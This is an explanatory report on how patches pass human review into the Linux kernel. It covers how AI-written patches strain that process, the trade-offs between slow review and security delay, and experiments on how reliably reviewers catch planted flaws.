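# What slow human code review protects in critical software, and what survives when AI writes the patches

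## How a change gets into the Linux kernel

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it becomes part of that program. Linux kernel developers do this in public and largely by e-mail. A kernel is the core of an operating system. It divides the processor and memory among running programs and operates the hardware for them. Linus Torvalds started Linux in the early 1990s and still decides what enters the main version, which developers call the mainline. Version 7.3, which he released on October 18, 2026, was the largest so far, with 18,765 changes from 3,021 developers, according to *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). Six months earlier, *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (Corbet, 2026) counted 14,251 changes from 2,362 people. AI tools account for part of the growth, and they can write changes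 much faster than people can read them.

Yoshitake Kobayashi of the Civil Infrastructure Platform, which maintains Linux for industry, told a conference that Linux runs in energy, transport and building-automation systems (LWN, *Leading items*, 2025). Power plants and railways can keep these systems for up to 50 years, so a kernel fault can remain in services that whole populations need for a long time.

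### Writing and posting a patch

Developers call a proposed change to source code a patch. It consists of the lines to remove and the lines to add, with a message that explains them; once someone records it in the project's history it becomes a commit. A patch can be tiny and still cost a great deal of work. Torvalds went through 18 restarts and 24 debugging patches in pursuit of a one-line bug in an Intel graphics driver, with some help from AI, according to It's FOSS's *Linux 7.3 is Shaping Up to Be One of The Most Performance-Focused*. (A driver is the part of the kernel that operates one kind of device.)

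Suppose an engineer finds a similar slip in the driver for a network card. The card occasionally fails to work after the computer wakes from sleep, and she has a three-line repair. In *Submitting patches*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, the developers ask her to describe in plain English the problem, what a user would notice and what the repair does, so that a reader can compare the code with its purpose. Each patch should make one change that a reader can check. If the repair needs several steps, she sends a patch series, which is a set of patches that make one larger change. The kernel has to build and run after every patch, because people who later hunt for a bug by testing successive versions may stop at any point in the series.

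She adds tags, which are short lines in a fixed format, below the message. A Fixes tag names the earlier change that introduced the bug. Reviewers use it to see where the error began, and maintainers of older versions use it to tell which versions need the repair. With a Signed-off-by line, she certifies under a known identity that she wrote the patch or may pass it on under its open-source licence. She does not certify that the code works. The rules that came with version 7.0 forbid AI agents from adding this line, It's FOSS reported in *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*. The same rules required an Assisted-by line disclosing the use of an AI tool, until the maintainers decided in October 2026 to drop that requirement.

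The developer then sends the patch as plain text to a public mailing list and to the maintainers concerned. Each subsystem of the kernel, such as memory management or networking, has its own maintainers, who decide which patches to accept and pass them upward. A file in the source code names the maintainers. Finding the right one matters because a patch sent to the wrong mailing list may get no answer.

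### Comments and new versions

A reviewer is anyone who reads a patch and comments on it before a maintainer accepts it. Maintainers often review patches too. Reviewers quote lines from the patch in their replies and write objections underneath. The contributor should expect comments within two or three weeks, and Linux kernel documentation advises waiting at least a week before sending a reminder. She has to answer every comment. If a question does not lead to a code change, she should still add an explanation to the code or the commit message so that the next reader does not have the same question.

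Revised patches go out as "v2", "v3" and so on. The networking list gets about 259 messages and 25 new commits a day. In the year to March 2026, a patch sent alone there went through 1.48 versions on average and a series through 2.41, according to the list's own statistics (netdev, 2026). Most small fixes therefore need one revision or none, but large and controversial changes can take years, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*.

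The patch may gain two more tags at this stage. A Reviewed-by line publicly names a reviewer who states that they carried out a technical review, sent their concerns to the author and were satisfied with the answers, and that they consider the patch worthwhile and free of known issues that would count against including it. They explicitly do not guarantee that it works. A Tested-by line names a person who has run the patch successfully "in some environment", which may be a single machine. If the engineer changes the patch substantially afterwards, she should remove both lines, because the reviewer and tester checked different code.

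### From the maintainer's tree to linux-next

A networking maintainer who accepts the patch applies it to the subsystem's tree, its own copy of the kernel source, and adds a second Signed-off-by below the author's. The commit then carries the names of its author and of people who handled it. The networking tree also receives patches from smaller trees, such as those for wireless or network drivers, and Torvalds merges the networking tree as a whole. This chain of trees rarely has more than two or three links.

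Developers call this arrangement a chain of trust. Torvalds sometimes looks closely at the patches he receives, but he usually trusts the maintainers below him not to send bad ones. According to the Linux kernel documentation, he personally chose only 112 of the more than 9,500 patches in 2.6.38, an old release. So the subsystem maintainer almost always decides, in effect, whether a three-line driver fix gets in.

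The patch then moves from the maintainer's tree into linux-next, a test tree that combines the subsystems' work every day and approximates what the mainline will look like after the next round of merging. Conflicts between subsystems show up here. Brown (2026) told Torvalds in *-next status as at v7.1* that 11,633 commits were waiting in linux-next on June 15, 2026, and also listed two trees with faulty sign-offs.

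How long a patch stays there depends on what it does. LWN reported that participants at the December 2025 Maintainers Summit, a yearly meeting of leading kernel developers, agreed that an obvious fix for a bug that affects other people should go to Torvalds within about a week, in time for his next test version. A less obvious fix should wait longer. New features and non-urgent fixes stay until the next merge window, which may be two months away.

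Linux-next is a weaker filter than its place in the process suggests. Mark Brown, who helps to run it, told the summit that some maintainers' branches never enter it, and that one maintainer keeps fixes out because he does not want them tested next to new features. Ted Ts'o, a filesystem developer, considered the combined tree too unreliable for his own tests. A lack of reported problems is also hard to interpret. In a November 2026 request to Torvalds, copied in OpenNET's *Latest Linux kernel releases*, Greg Kroah-Hartman wrote that the removal of a driver had been in linux-next "for quite a while with no reported issues". But he also said that nobody used the driver any more, so there was no one to report a problem. For the network card, a month without reported problems in linux-next is good evidence only if someone who owns the card has been running the tree.

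### The merge window, the candidates and the stable releases

The development of 7.3 shows how the release schedule works. Torvalds released its predecessor, 7.2, on August 16, 2026, according to BayLibre, a company that contributes to the kernel. That opened the merge window, the period of about two weeks in which he accepts new work from the subsystem trees. During a window he does about 30 merges a day, which can bring in close to 1,000 patches. He closed this one on August 30 with the first release candidate, 7.3-rc1, and another candidate was due every Sunday up to rc7 on October 11, according to OSTechNix (2026). The final version followed a week later. This nine-week cycle is typical. Version 7.0 also took nine weeks, and 6.19 took ten.

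After the first release candidate, Torvalds accepts almost nothing but fixes. Thousands of people can now run the combined code on their own machines, and they look mainly for regressions, which are things that worked before a change and fail after it. Kernel developers treat a regression as worse than an ordinary bug, and before the release they are likely to remove a patch that causes one. They decide whether a version is ready mainly by checking the list of known regressions. Most versions are released with a handful still on the list, because patches for the next merge window accumulate during a delay, and more patches bring more regressions.

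Once the network-card fix is in the mainline, Kroah-Hartman's stable team can also add it to updates for versions that people already use. The team accepts a patch only if it fixes a significant bug and is already in the mainline. It works quickly, and had reached 7.3.7 by November 30, six weeks after the release of 7.3, according to OpenNET. Ordinary versions get these updates for a little more than one development cycle, and a few long-term versions, including the industrial ones, get them for years. Most installations run a stable version or a manufacturer's selection of patches, not the newest mainline, so most owners of the card get the fix this way.

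If the engineer had posted her patch in early July and it had waited for the August window, it would have taken about fifteen weeks to reach a finished release. An urgent fix moves faster because the maintainer sends it to Torvalds between windows. It goes into the next weekly candidate, and the stable team can pick it up soon after. Many patches go this way. Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, reported for 7.3 that his subsystem had merged 632 patches as immediate fixes and 648 for the next release, according to Vaughan-Nichols.

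### Who reads the patches

Anyone may review patches, and some reviewers are volunteers, but company employees do much of the work. Corbet found that people known to have no employer wrote 4.2% of the changes in version 7.0, while Intel's staff alone wrote 10.8%. He could not establish who employed the author for another 11.7% of the changes. The companies that employ maintainers differ somewhat from those that employ authors. *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) shows that Meta's employees wrote only 2.6% of the changes in that version but supplied 11.8% of the sign-offs added by people other than the author, the largest share. Engineers at Bootlin, a smaller firm, wrote 144 commits for 7.0 and reviewed or merged 152 patches from other people.

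The work is unevenly divided. One developer, Charles Keepax, is credited with 310 reviews in the 70 days of the 6.19 cycle, more than four a day, mostly in sound drivers. Kicinski signed off 991 patches by others in the same period. Most maintainers also have day jobs in which other people's patches are a low priority.

Many accepted changes carry no Reviewed-by line, which is a reviewer's formal statement that they have reviewed the patch. The line appeared on 54% of commits in 7.0 and 51.4% in 6.16, released in July 2025, as LWN reported. Tested-by, in which a named person publicly vouches for a successful test, appeared on only 9.4% in both versions. These figures are a poor measure of how much reading takes place. A maintainer who studies a patch closely and then applies it need add only a Signed-off-by, and a Reviewed-by line does not show whether the reviewer spent two minutes or two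 days.

### Where AI enters

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text and code that can read and write both. An AI agent is an LLM that carries out a multi-step task, such as finding a bug, writing a patch and running tests. An AI-written patch is one whose code comes mostly from an LLM, whoever submits it. An AI reviewer is an LLM system that comments on patches. Sashiko is the main one used for the kernel.

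Kernel developers saw few AI-written patches at first, then received many in a short time. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) reports that in mid-2025 the kernel developer Sasha Levin disclosed at a conference that an LLM had generated one of his patches, which surprised the maintainer who had accepted it, among others. That December Torvalds still thought that LLMs had written little kernel code. LWN's *The 7.0 kernel has been released* records that by April 2026 he suspected AI tools were behind the stream of small fixes he was receiving, and wondered whether this was the "new normal". Kicinski estimated that between a third and a half of his subsystem's 648 patches for 7.3 looked like low-priority AI-driven fixes and cleanups. "We are completely overwhelmed, of course," he wrote, though his team already used several advanced LLMs to help with review. On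 November 1 the maintainer of the real-time clock drivers told Torvalds, in a message on OpenNET's list, that he had yet to review multiple sets of LLM-generated fixes.

### What review is supposed to protect

The most familiar argument for all this review is that it finds ordinary bugs. A reviewer may notice that the network-card fix works in the common case but leaves a lock held when the card fails to respond. The weeks in linux-next and the release candidates give people time to test that the code runs on real hardware. Cards sold under one name can differ internally, so a fix that looks right in review may still stop an older model from starting.

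Review is also supposed to ensure that someone answers for the code. In the 2025 debate that Corbet described, Al Viro, a long-standing kernel developer, said that for any patch, whatever its origin, "there must be somebody able to handle active questioning". The engineer should be able to explain why her three lines are right, and should be available if they turn out to be wrong.

A maintainer may also know things that nobody has written down, such as why the same repair failed when someone tried it years ago, or that a strange-looking delay in the driver is there for one manufacturer's faulty chip. The maintainer applies that knowledge to the patch by objecting on a public list, which also passes it on to the engineer and anyone else who reads the thread.

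The remaining claim is that review makes sabotage harder. An outsider who wants to plant a weakness in the kernel must get it past reviewers who ask what each change is for, and must submit it under a name that stays in the record. If the weakness gets through, the result is a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker alters software before it reaches the users who trust it.

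## Why slowness might protect, and when it does harm

When kernel developers defend the slow route into Linux, "slow" can mean that people spend hours reviewing a patch, that weeks pass before most users receive it, or that several people review it independently. These often go together, but a patch can also sit in linux-next for two months without anyone opening it, or four people can read it in an afternoon.

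### Attention, calendar time and independent readers

Attention protects against faults that a person can find by thinking. In ten minutes, a reviewer of the network-card fix can check that its three lines match the commit message. She needs longer to see that the driver keeps holding a lock when the card fails to respond, because she has to trace code that almost never runs. A deliberate weakness is probably harder to spot than an honest mistake, because its author has tried to make it look ordinary.

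Calendar time protects against faults that appear in use, provided someone runs the code during that time. The owner of a laptop that no longer wakes up can notice the fault without understanding the patch that caused it. Testing by use also handles large numbers of patches better than reading does, because anyone who runs a release candidate tests every change her machine uses at once. If something breaks, she can test a version from the middle of the list of changes, learn which half contains the fault, and repeat. That takes about 14 tests for either the 14,251 changes in version 7.0 or the 18,765 in 7.3. Doubling the number of patches doubles the reading but adds only one test to the search.

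Independent readers guard against one person's blind spots or bad faith. Suppose one reviewer catches 60% of defective patches. Adding a second, equally good reviewer whose misses are unrelated to the first's would cut the share that gets through from 40% to 16%. The second reviewer adds little if both tend to miss the same faults, perhaps because they both trust the author.

LLMs directly threaten the attention each patch gets, because they add patches without adding hours of human reading. They don't by themselves shorten the release cycle or remove the second reader. Version 7.3 took nine weeks, the same as 7.0, with almost a third more changes. A project loses these protections only if it chooses to shorten the cycle or drop independent review, though a long queue of patches makes that tempting.

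*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company through an AI productivity mandate and found that it kept pace mainly by bypassing human review. The share of pull requests (each roughly equivalent to a patch series) with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Pull requests per developer grew 1.8-fold, but those that undid an earlier change grew only 1.4-fold, which is mildly reassuring about AI review. However, developers undo a change only after someone notices the fault, and a company can often replace its own software far more easily than a railway can replace a kernel.

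The kernel's networking maintainers have considered a smaller step in the same direction. In an August 2026 message to Torvalds, quoted in a thread started by davidgerard, they raised the idea of LLMs "maybe applying patches" that trusted people have already reviewed. Today a maintainer handles such a patch after the reviewer does. If an LLM took the maintainer's place, the reviewer might be the only person who had read it. Human review may also decline without any such decision. Kicinski (2026), in *netdev development stats for 7.0*, reported a slight decline in human reviews during the first cycle in which an AI reviewer read every networking submission. The ratio of reviews between companies fell by 2%. A winter break makes that cycle hard to compare with others, and Kicinski hoped that AI review was not the cause, but his main concern was that it would discourage people from participating.

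### Effort as a filter

An author who spent weeks writing a patch had already shown that she wanted the change. She had probably also learned enough to answer questions about it and repair it later. Economists call such effort a costly signal. Reviewers can treat it as evidence of commitment because an uncommitted person would not have made the effort.

In 2026 Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, described what happens when the effort disappears. A newcomer sent many machine-generated patches meant to fill in the memory-management documentation. A few reviewers asked sharp questions, but more than a week after sending the patches, the newcomer had not replied. Corbet thought someone who had written that many pages by hand would have made at least a minimal attempt to defend them. He regards part of the struggle to get a patch accepted as an "are you serious?" test.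 He worried that people who submit machine-generated code may not care enough to stay and fix the problems, and that they may not be able to, since they probably do not understand what they sent.

People abandoned patches long before LLMs. One reply to Corbet described a familiar sequence in which someone posts a barely working feature without tests, and a few months later someone else asks why it hasn't been merged. Another pointed out that most small projects get only passing contributors. According to slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, LPC (2025), maintainers spend more than 10% of their time on patches from one-time contributors. The pattern is also common outside the kernel. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) analysed 33,707 pull requests written by AI agents. Projects merged 28.3% of them instantly, but the agents' side often stopped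 replying when reviewers gave subjective feedback.

In Corbet's case the test arguably worked, since the silence exposed the newcomer's lack of commitment. But the burden had shifted from the sender, who would once have spent weeks writing, to the reviewers, who spent hours reading. Sasha Levin, whose own LLM-generated patch had surprised the maintainer who accepted it, made the general point in December 2025 that a patch takes seconds to generate and hours to review. Until recently, the work of writing patches limited how many anyone could send.

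Networking reviewer Andrew Lunn doubted that this was new. He wrote in January 2026 that he already saw many patches by people without expertise, and that LLMs might only increase the number. Stoakes (2026), a memory-management developer, replied in the thread *Provide guidelines for tool-generated content* that the difference was the order of magnitude. Stoakes has the stronger argument, because reviewers' hours are limited and the number of patches alone can use them up. The extra work per patch looks modest by comparison. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

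Projects can try to move the work of review back to the sender. In the same debate, Levin (2026) quoted wording by Dan Carpenter that asks people to review their own patches carefully before they start public review, but nobody can check that they have. Another suggestion, in the replies to Corbet, is to copy mail servers that reject an unfamiliar sender's first attempt and accept the message if the sender tries again. That would deter a person who has lost interest, but an agent can retry with almost no effort. An agent can also answer reviewers' questions. Corbet had heard of maintainers who discovered that a contributor was passing their questions to an LLM and pasting back the answers. A fluent reply from such a contributor is not evidence that they understand the patch.

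The obvious objection is that a three-line fix that stops a crash is equally useful whether its author spent a month or a minute on it. One kernel developer said in the thread *remove the requirement for LLM attribution* that he did not care what tool or process produced a patch as long as it passed his review. Effort is also a doubtful measure of merit. A person can spend weeks on a bad idea and defend it harder because of that work, a patient saboteur will answer every question, and the owner of an obscure card may have a correct fix but no time for a long argument.

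This reply is convincing for small repairs that leave little to maintain, and agents' pull requests also seem to do best on this kind of work. It is weaker for a new driver or many pages of documentation, because accepting them commits somebody to years of upkeep. In those cases the maintainer needs to know about the contributor as well as the code.

The kernel's staging drivers contain simple cleanup jobs on which newcomers learn how to submit patches, according to It's FOSS's *While Torvalds Makes Peace With AI in Linux*. An LLM could do these jobs quickly, but then newcomers would learn nothing from them. In August 2026 Kroah-Hartman announced that he would reject LLM-generated patches to these drivers, except for security fixes that the sender had tested on the actual hardware.

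### When patches arrive faster than people can read them

A simple queue makes the effect of volume easier to see. The figures here are illustrative and do not describe any real subsystem. A team can review 40 patch series a week. If new series arrive at random, a standard result from queueing theory gives the mean time that a series spends in the system, from its arrival to the end of its review:

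mean time in weeks = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

At 30 arrivals a week, the mean time is 1/10 of a week, or about 17 hours. At 38 arrivals, it is half a week. The workload has risen by about a quarter and the time has grown fivefold, because a team with almost no slack cannot catch up after a busy day. At 44 arrivals, the formula no longer applies. Four more series arrive each week than the team can review, so the backlog keeps growing. After a year it contains 208 series, more than five weeks of work.

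Now the team halves the time it spends on each review. Its capacity doubles to 80 series a week and the backlog disappears. But hurried reviewers miss more, so suppose they catch 40% of defective series instead of 60%. If one series in ten is defective, 4.4 of the 44 that arrive each week are defective. At the lower detection rate, 2.64 pass, compared with 1.76 if the team had reviewed all 44 at the old pace.

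But the original team could not have done that. At the old pace it reviews 40 series, of which 4 are bad, and 1.6 of those pass. Reviewing faster therefore lets through about one more bad series a week, along with 3.6 more good ones. That may be acceptable if the defects are spelling mistakes in documentation, but it is a poor trade if a defect stops a substation controller from restarting. The team also cut review time more than it needed to. Spending a fifth less time on each series would raise capacity to 50 and bring the mean time to just over a day. If detection fell in proportion, to 52%, about 2.1 bad series would pass.

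The model assumes that patch series arrive at a steady average rate, that review times vary randomly around a fixed mean, and that the team reviews the series in order, as a single reviewer would. It also assumes that each series needs one review and that no one abandons a series. The detection rates are invented.

Real review capacity is less steady. On July 17, 2026, the networking maintainers told Torvalds that conferences had delayed their weekly batch of fixes and that the next batch would be larger than usual (quoted by the automatic notifier patchwork-bot+netdevbpf, 2026). Almost two weeks later, Abeni (2026) reported in *Networking for v7.2-rc6* that the backlog of the past weeks was "not done yet". A team with plenty of spare capacity would probably have recovered sooner.

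Reviewers also have to read revised versions of a series. Kicinski found that the average networking series went from 1.96 versions to 2.24 once AI review began to catch more problems. If every version needed a full reading, a team that could do 40 readings a week would finish about 18 series, down from about 20. This overstates the loss, because later versions usually take less time than the first, but catching more problems does use some of the team's capacity.

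Overload can also drive reviewers away. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that Stoakes announced in November 2026 that, because of the volume of AI-generated series, he would generally stop reviewing outside the areas he maintains. The model keeps capacity at 40 however long the queue becomes, but in a project where reviewers can leave, a growing queue may reduce it.

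Other departures from the model help. Maintainers can take an urgent fix first, reject an obviously poor series in a minute, or refuse a whole category, as Kroah-Hartman did. Some senders give up. And if many AI-written patches repair old bugs, fewer patches may arrive as developers work through those bugs. In November, Torvalds reported a first sign of this in bpf, the part of the kernel that runs small sandboxed programs, where fixes were apparently coming in faster than new reports.

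Company data are consistent with a review bottleneck but do not prove one. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from the analytics firm Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, while review time rose by 91%. Their average pull request was also 154% larger, which could account for much of the extra time. By contrast, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found that accepted pull requests from OpenAI's Codex closed in a median of 18 minutes, against 3.9 hours for people's. The paper suggests that this speed may reflect superficial review. Simpler tasks could also explain it, and elapsed time is a poor guide to how long anyone spent reading.

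### What delay costs

Slow review can do harm when a patch fixes a security hole, because the hole stays open while the patch waits. Public review can add to the danger, because a patch on a mailing list shows everyone where the fault is, and attackers can use the same LLMs as reviewers to understand it.

Attackers now often start before any fix exists. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, Google's threat researchers measured an average time to exploit of 63 days in 2018. By 2024 the average was −1 day, and for 2025 they estimated −7, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before a patch was available. In *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly report of Google's security firm Mandiant, Kutscher (2026) connects this with attacks on network equipment such as routers, which often lack monitoring software.

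The average covers only flaws that somebody exploited, and a few long-running secret attacks can lower it a lot, so it doesn't show that attackers will use a typical kernel bug within a week, or at all. But when attackers are already using a flaw, each day of review gives them time for more break-ins. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Rapid7 sells protection against such attacks, and better detection may explain part of the increase, but the increase still suggests that slow review can do harm.

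AI explains little of the trend up to 2025. Kutscher did not consider that year's breaches the direct result of AI, and attributed the vast majority of intrusions to human and systemic failures. This changed in 2026. The Register, quoted by Slashdot, reported that after Anthropic introduced its bug-finding model Mythos in April, developers could find many more flaws, and attackers increasingly went after flaws that AI had found. A bug that nobody had noticed for ten years used to be fairly safe to leave for another month, but waiting is less safe if anyone with a capable model can find it.

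Applying every AI-written fix immediately would not solve the problem. In a thread Kroah-Hartman started as gregkh (2026), a commenter quotes his estimate that at least a third of the security results from even the best tools are "flat out wrong or harmful". A maintainer with thirty such reports might have ten bad ones and would have to check them carefully to tell which, though delay does the most harm when it holds up the other twenty.

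### Waiting before installing a new version

Most programs depend on packages, ready-made components that developers download from public registries. Developers who use packages can add a delay of their own. In November 2025 the security engineer William Woodruff proposed that they wait some days before installing a new version. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), eight of the ten supply-chain attacks he examined had a window of opportunity of less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have avoided most of them. Willison (2026) lists npm, the package manager for JavaScript, among the tools that have since added such a setting, which npm did in February 2026.

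GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a typical attack. In September 2025 someone tricked an npm maintainer into giving up his credentials and published malicious versions of packages with more than 2 billion combined downloads a week. The community caught them in about two hours, but a tool that updates automatically can install a new version within minutes. GitHub reviewed 21 incidents from 2018 to 2026 and concluded that waiting before updating would have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. Its update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days by default before proposing a new version.

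Lists like these favour the proposal somewhat, because they can include only attacks that someone has discovered. GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against a dormant backdoor, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system. The backdoor in the compression library xz was public for about five weeks before someone found it, so neither three days nor seven would have helped. The critique *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) disputes the description of the method in Woodruff's post as free, easy and very effective, and accepts only that it is easy. Waiting also helps only if somebody examines the package in the meantime. Scanners and researchers can do so without adopting it, but if ordinary users are the ones who discover an attack, they will discover it later when all of them wait.

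Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* adds that age is a weak proxy for trust and that waiting also delays security patches. Sonatype sells software supply-chain tools, so it has a commercial interest in the question, but waiting does conflict with patching quickly. GitHub deals with this by exempting security updates from the three-day wait.

The kernel has a similar exception, a faster route for urgent fixes. AI-written patches also use that route. Torvalds attributed the size of the second release candidate for version 7.4 partly to "various AI fixes". On the usual schedule, those fixes had about six weeks of public testing ahead of them, while a fix that enters the last candidate gets one week.

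## What experiments show about reviewers and AI-written patches

Careful review protects users only if reviewers find faults. The kernel's records are a poor guide to how often they do, because they list only the faults that somebody noticed. Researchers instead plant faults in code, ask developers to review it, and count how many of those faults they report.

### How many planted flaws reviewers find

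Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, ran such a test online with 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional programming experience. Each reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays, without knowing that the study was about security. All of them saw new code that failed to check what a user had entered. The code shown to 80 participants was open to SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types database commands into an input field. The code shown to the other 66 accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, and a user could profit from that.

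The SQL injection was much easier to find. Of the 80 people who could have reported it, 52 did (65%), compared with 14 of 66 for the negative number (21%). Both flaws come from the same omission and a similar check would fix either, so the SQL injection was probably easier to find because it was more familiar. Participants who caught it often said that it was common and easy to notice, or that they had seen it before.

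The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and let those who had missed it look again. This time, 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative number did. Sixty participants, or 41%, never found their flaw. Some had mistaken an unrelated bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the vulnerability.

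In the network-card fix, holding on to a lock when the device fails to respond would be more like the SQL injection, because kernel developers know that mistake well. A fault that appears only because one model of the card behaves oddly is more like the negative number, and a reviewer could miss it even after a warning.

People who reviewed code often, or who thought about vulnerabilities when they wrote it, did better, but years of professional experience made no significant difference. Braz and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on security review, in which none of 30 hired developers found all seven known flaws in a small web application. The more experienced developers in that experiment were not necessarily more accurate.

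What reviewers are looking for seems to matter more. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people a code change with two flaws. It put sensitive user data into an error message and protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break. Of 33 participants who got no special instructions, one (3%) found the leaked data and seven (21%) found the weak algorithm. Of another 41 who read beforehand that the researchers were interested in security issues, 19 (46%) found the leak and 25 (61%) found the algorithm. The paper describes this as an eightfold increase, which refers to the odds of finding a flaw.

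Adding a security checklist to that instruction had no measurable benefit, even when the researchers shortened the checklist to fit the two flaws. This casts doubt on the idea that written guidance can make up for a reviewer's lack of knowledge. Several people who missed the MD5 problem despite having the checklist said they hadn't known the algorithm was weak.

A maintainer who opens a driver patch to see whether it fixes the sleep problem is in much the same position as the 33 people without instructions. Asking her to think about security takes almost no effort, and on this evidence it would help a lot. But the participants got the request only once, for one change, and it might soon lose its effect if it came with every patch. The experiment also did not test whether people who look for security flaws overlook other faults.

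### Hurried reading and complicated code

There is only limited evidence that slower reading finds more flaws. In the 2022 experiment, people who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the leaked data, and people who reported interruptions were less likely to. Time had no clear connection with finding the weak algorithm. That makes sense, since a reader with more time can better follow where data goes but won't necessarily know which algorithms are broken. In the 2021 experiment, the length of the review made no significant difference. Participants in both experiments chose their own pace, so those who took longer may simply have been more conscientious. To test whether extra time helps, an experiment would have to assign people different amounts of it.

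The evidence about complexity is better. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 385 participants reviewed a code change and decided whether to accept a proposed revision of it. The researchers varied how complicated the code was and included both correct and wrong revisions. Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complicated. On platforms such as GitHub, a reviewer can accept a suggested revision with a single action, which makes it easy to do so even when the code is hard to follow.

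This matters for AI-written patches because, at the companies in the Faros data, teams that used AI heavily had much larger pull requests. But larger pull requests are not always more complicated, since a thousand lines of repetitive cleanup can be easier to check than three lines of locking code.

These detection rates should not be used directly as estimates for the kernel. The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code for web and office programs. In 2021 the researchers wrote code that belonged to no existing project, so that nobody would have an advantage from knowing it. This made the experiment fair, but it removed the main advantage of a maintainer who has looked after the same drivers for ten years. Most people who opened the experiments' web pages did not finish, and those who did may have been unusually motivated. The comparisons between groups are more likely to apply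 to the kernel than the percentages are, because the same weaknesses affected every group.

### When reviewers know that an AI wrote the code

Developers say they check AI-written code more carefully. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries and asked them the same questions about pull requests by people and by AI. Of these, 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes. The share who would block approval while they still had doubts was 19.4% for human-written changes and 43.9% for AI-written ones. Reasoning through the critical cases themselves was sufficient evidence to approve AI-written code for 55.2%, compared with 28.5% for human-written code. Fewer would accept good test coverage as sufficient when the code was AI-written.

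Experiments that varied only the label have mostly not found this extra caution. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, showed four pieces of code to 447 software engineers at Microsoft. They randomly varied whether the message with each piece said its author had used AI, and whether a label gave the author's rank as the lowest level or principal engineer. The AI statement had no detectable effect on how people rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they wrote. In the experiment on complexity, a human or AI label also made no statistically supported difference to what people accepted.

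Engineers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they believed a junior colleague had written it. The effect was small, but it is a little worrying for a project that relies on a chain of trust, because a respected name could make code look safer than it is. The number of comments did not change with the author's rank, so there is no sign that engineers challenged senior authors less often.

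There are several possible reasons why people report a caution that they don't show. Rahman and colleagues asked about human and AI authors in matched questions, which may have encouraged respondents to describe a contrast. They also asked about changes that an AI had substantially written, whereas the Microsoft engineers read a statement that a human author had used AI as a tool, which some of them may have overlooked. The engineers also had little reason to find AI use suspicious, since 97.8% of them used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues cite an earlier study at a large Chinese technology company in which reviewers who had not adopted AI rated its users as less competent, while reviewers who had adopted it hardly did.

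Three of the four pieces of code in the Microsoft experiment contained planted bugs, but the researchers analysed ratings and numbers of comments, not whether people found the bugs. This is a more serious gap for this report, because an engineer can give two pieces of code the same rating but search one harder for bugs.

A smaller experiment suggests that this can happen. Rahman and colleagues describe a 2024 laboratory study by Tang and colleagues, in which 28 students checked and repaired code written by an LLM. Those who knew where the code came from put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the participants could not reliably recognise machine-written code without help. The study used short fragments of code, and students in 2024 had less experience with AI than most professionals have now. Still, it suggests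 that the kernel may lose something by no longer requiring the Assisted-by line, because reviewers who would have read an AI-written patch differently may not notice that they have one. If nearly every patch carried the line, though, they would probably stop noticing it.

Outside the laboratory, reviewers do object more to AI-written code. The trade publication LeadDev describes a year-long study of 3.52 million changes at a large, unnamed technology company. AI-generated changes attracted 1.39 times as many comments as other changes and 1.92 times as many discussions that blocked acceptance. An AI label did not make the Microsoft engineers comment more on identical code, so reviewers at the other company may have been reacting to real problems. The comparison is loose because the AI and the people may have worked on different tasks.

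Submitters are supposed to do much of the checking before a reviewer sees the patch. In a survey of 116 people, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Nearly all had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who more often accepted code because it looked right also reported such bugs more often (correlation 0.66). These findings rely on people's own recollections, and running code on one's own machine is a smaller step than posting it to a kernel mailing list. Still, a maintainer who assumes that the sender has read the patch will sometimes be the first person to read it.

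### When an AI has already reviewed the code

An AI reviewer could serve as an independent second reader, but whether it does may depend on when the human sees its comments.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers, 28 of them working professionals. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, including wrong logic, duplicated code and misleading documentation. The developers wrote 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, they worked alone. In the second, they started from a review by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers falsely told them an AI had written.

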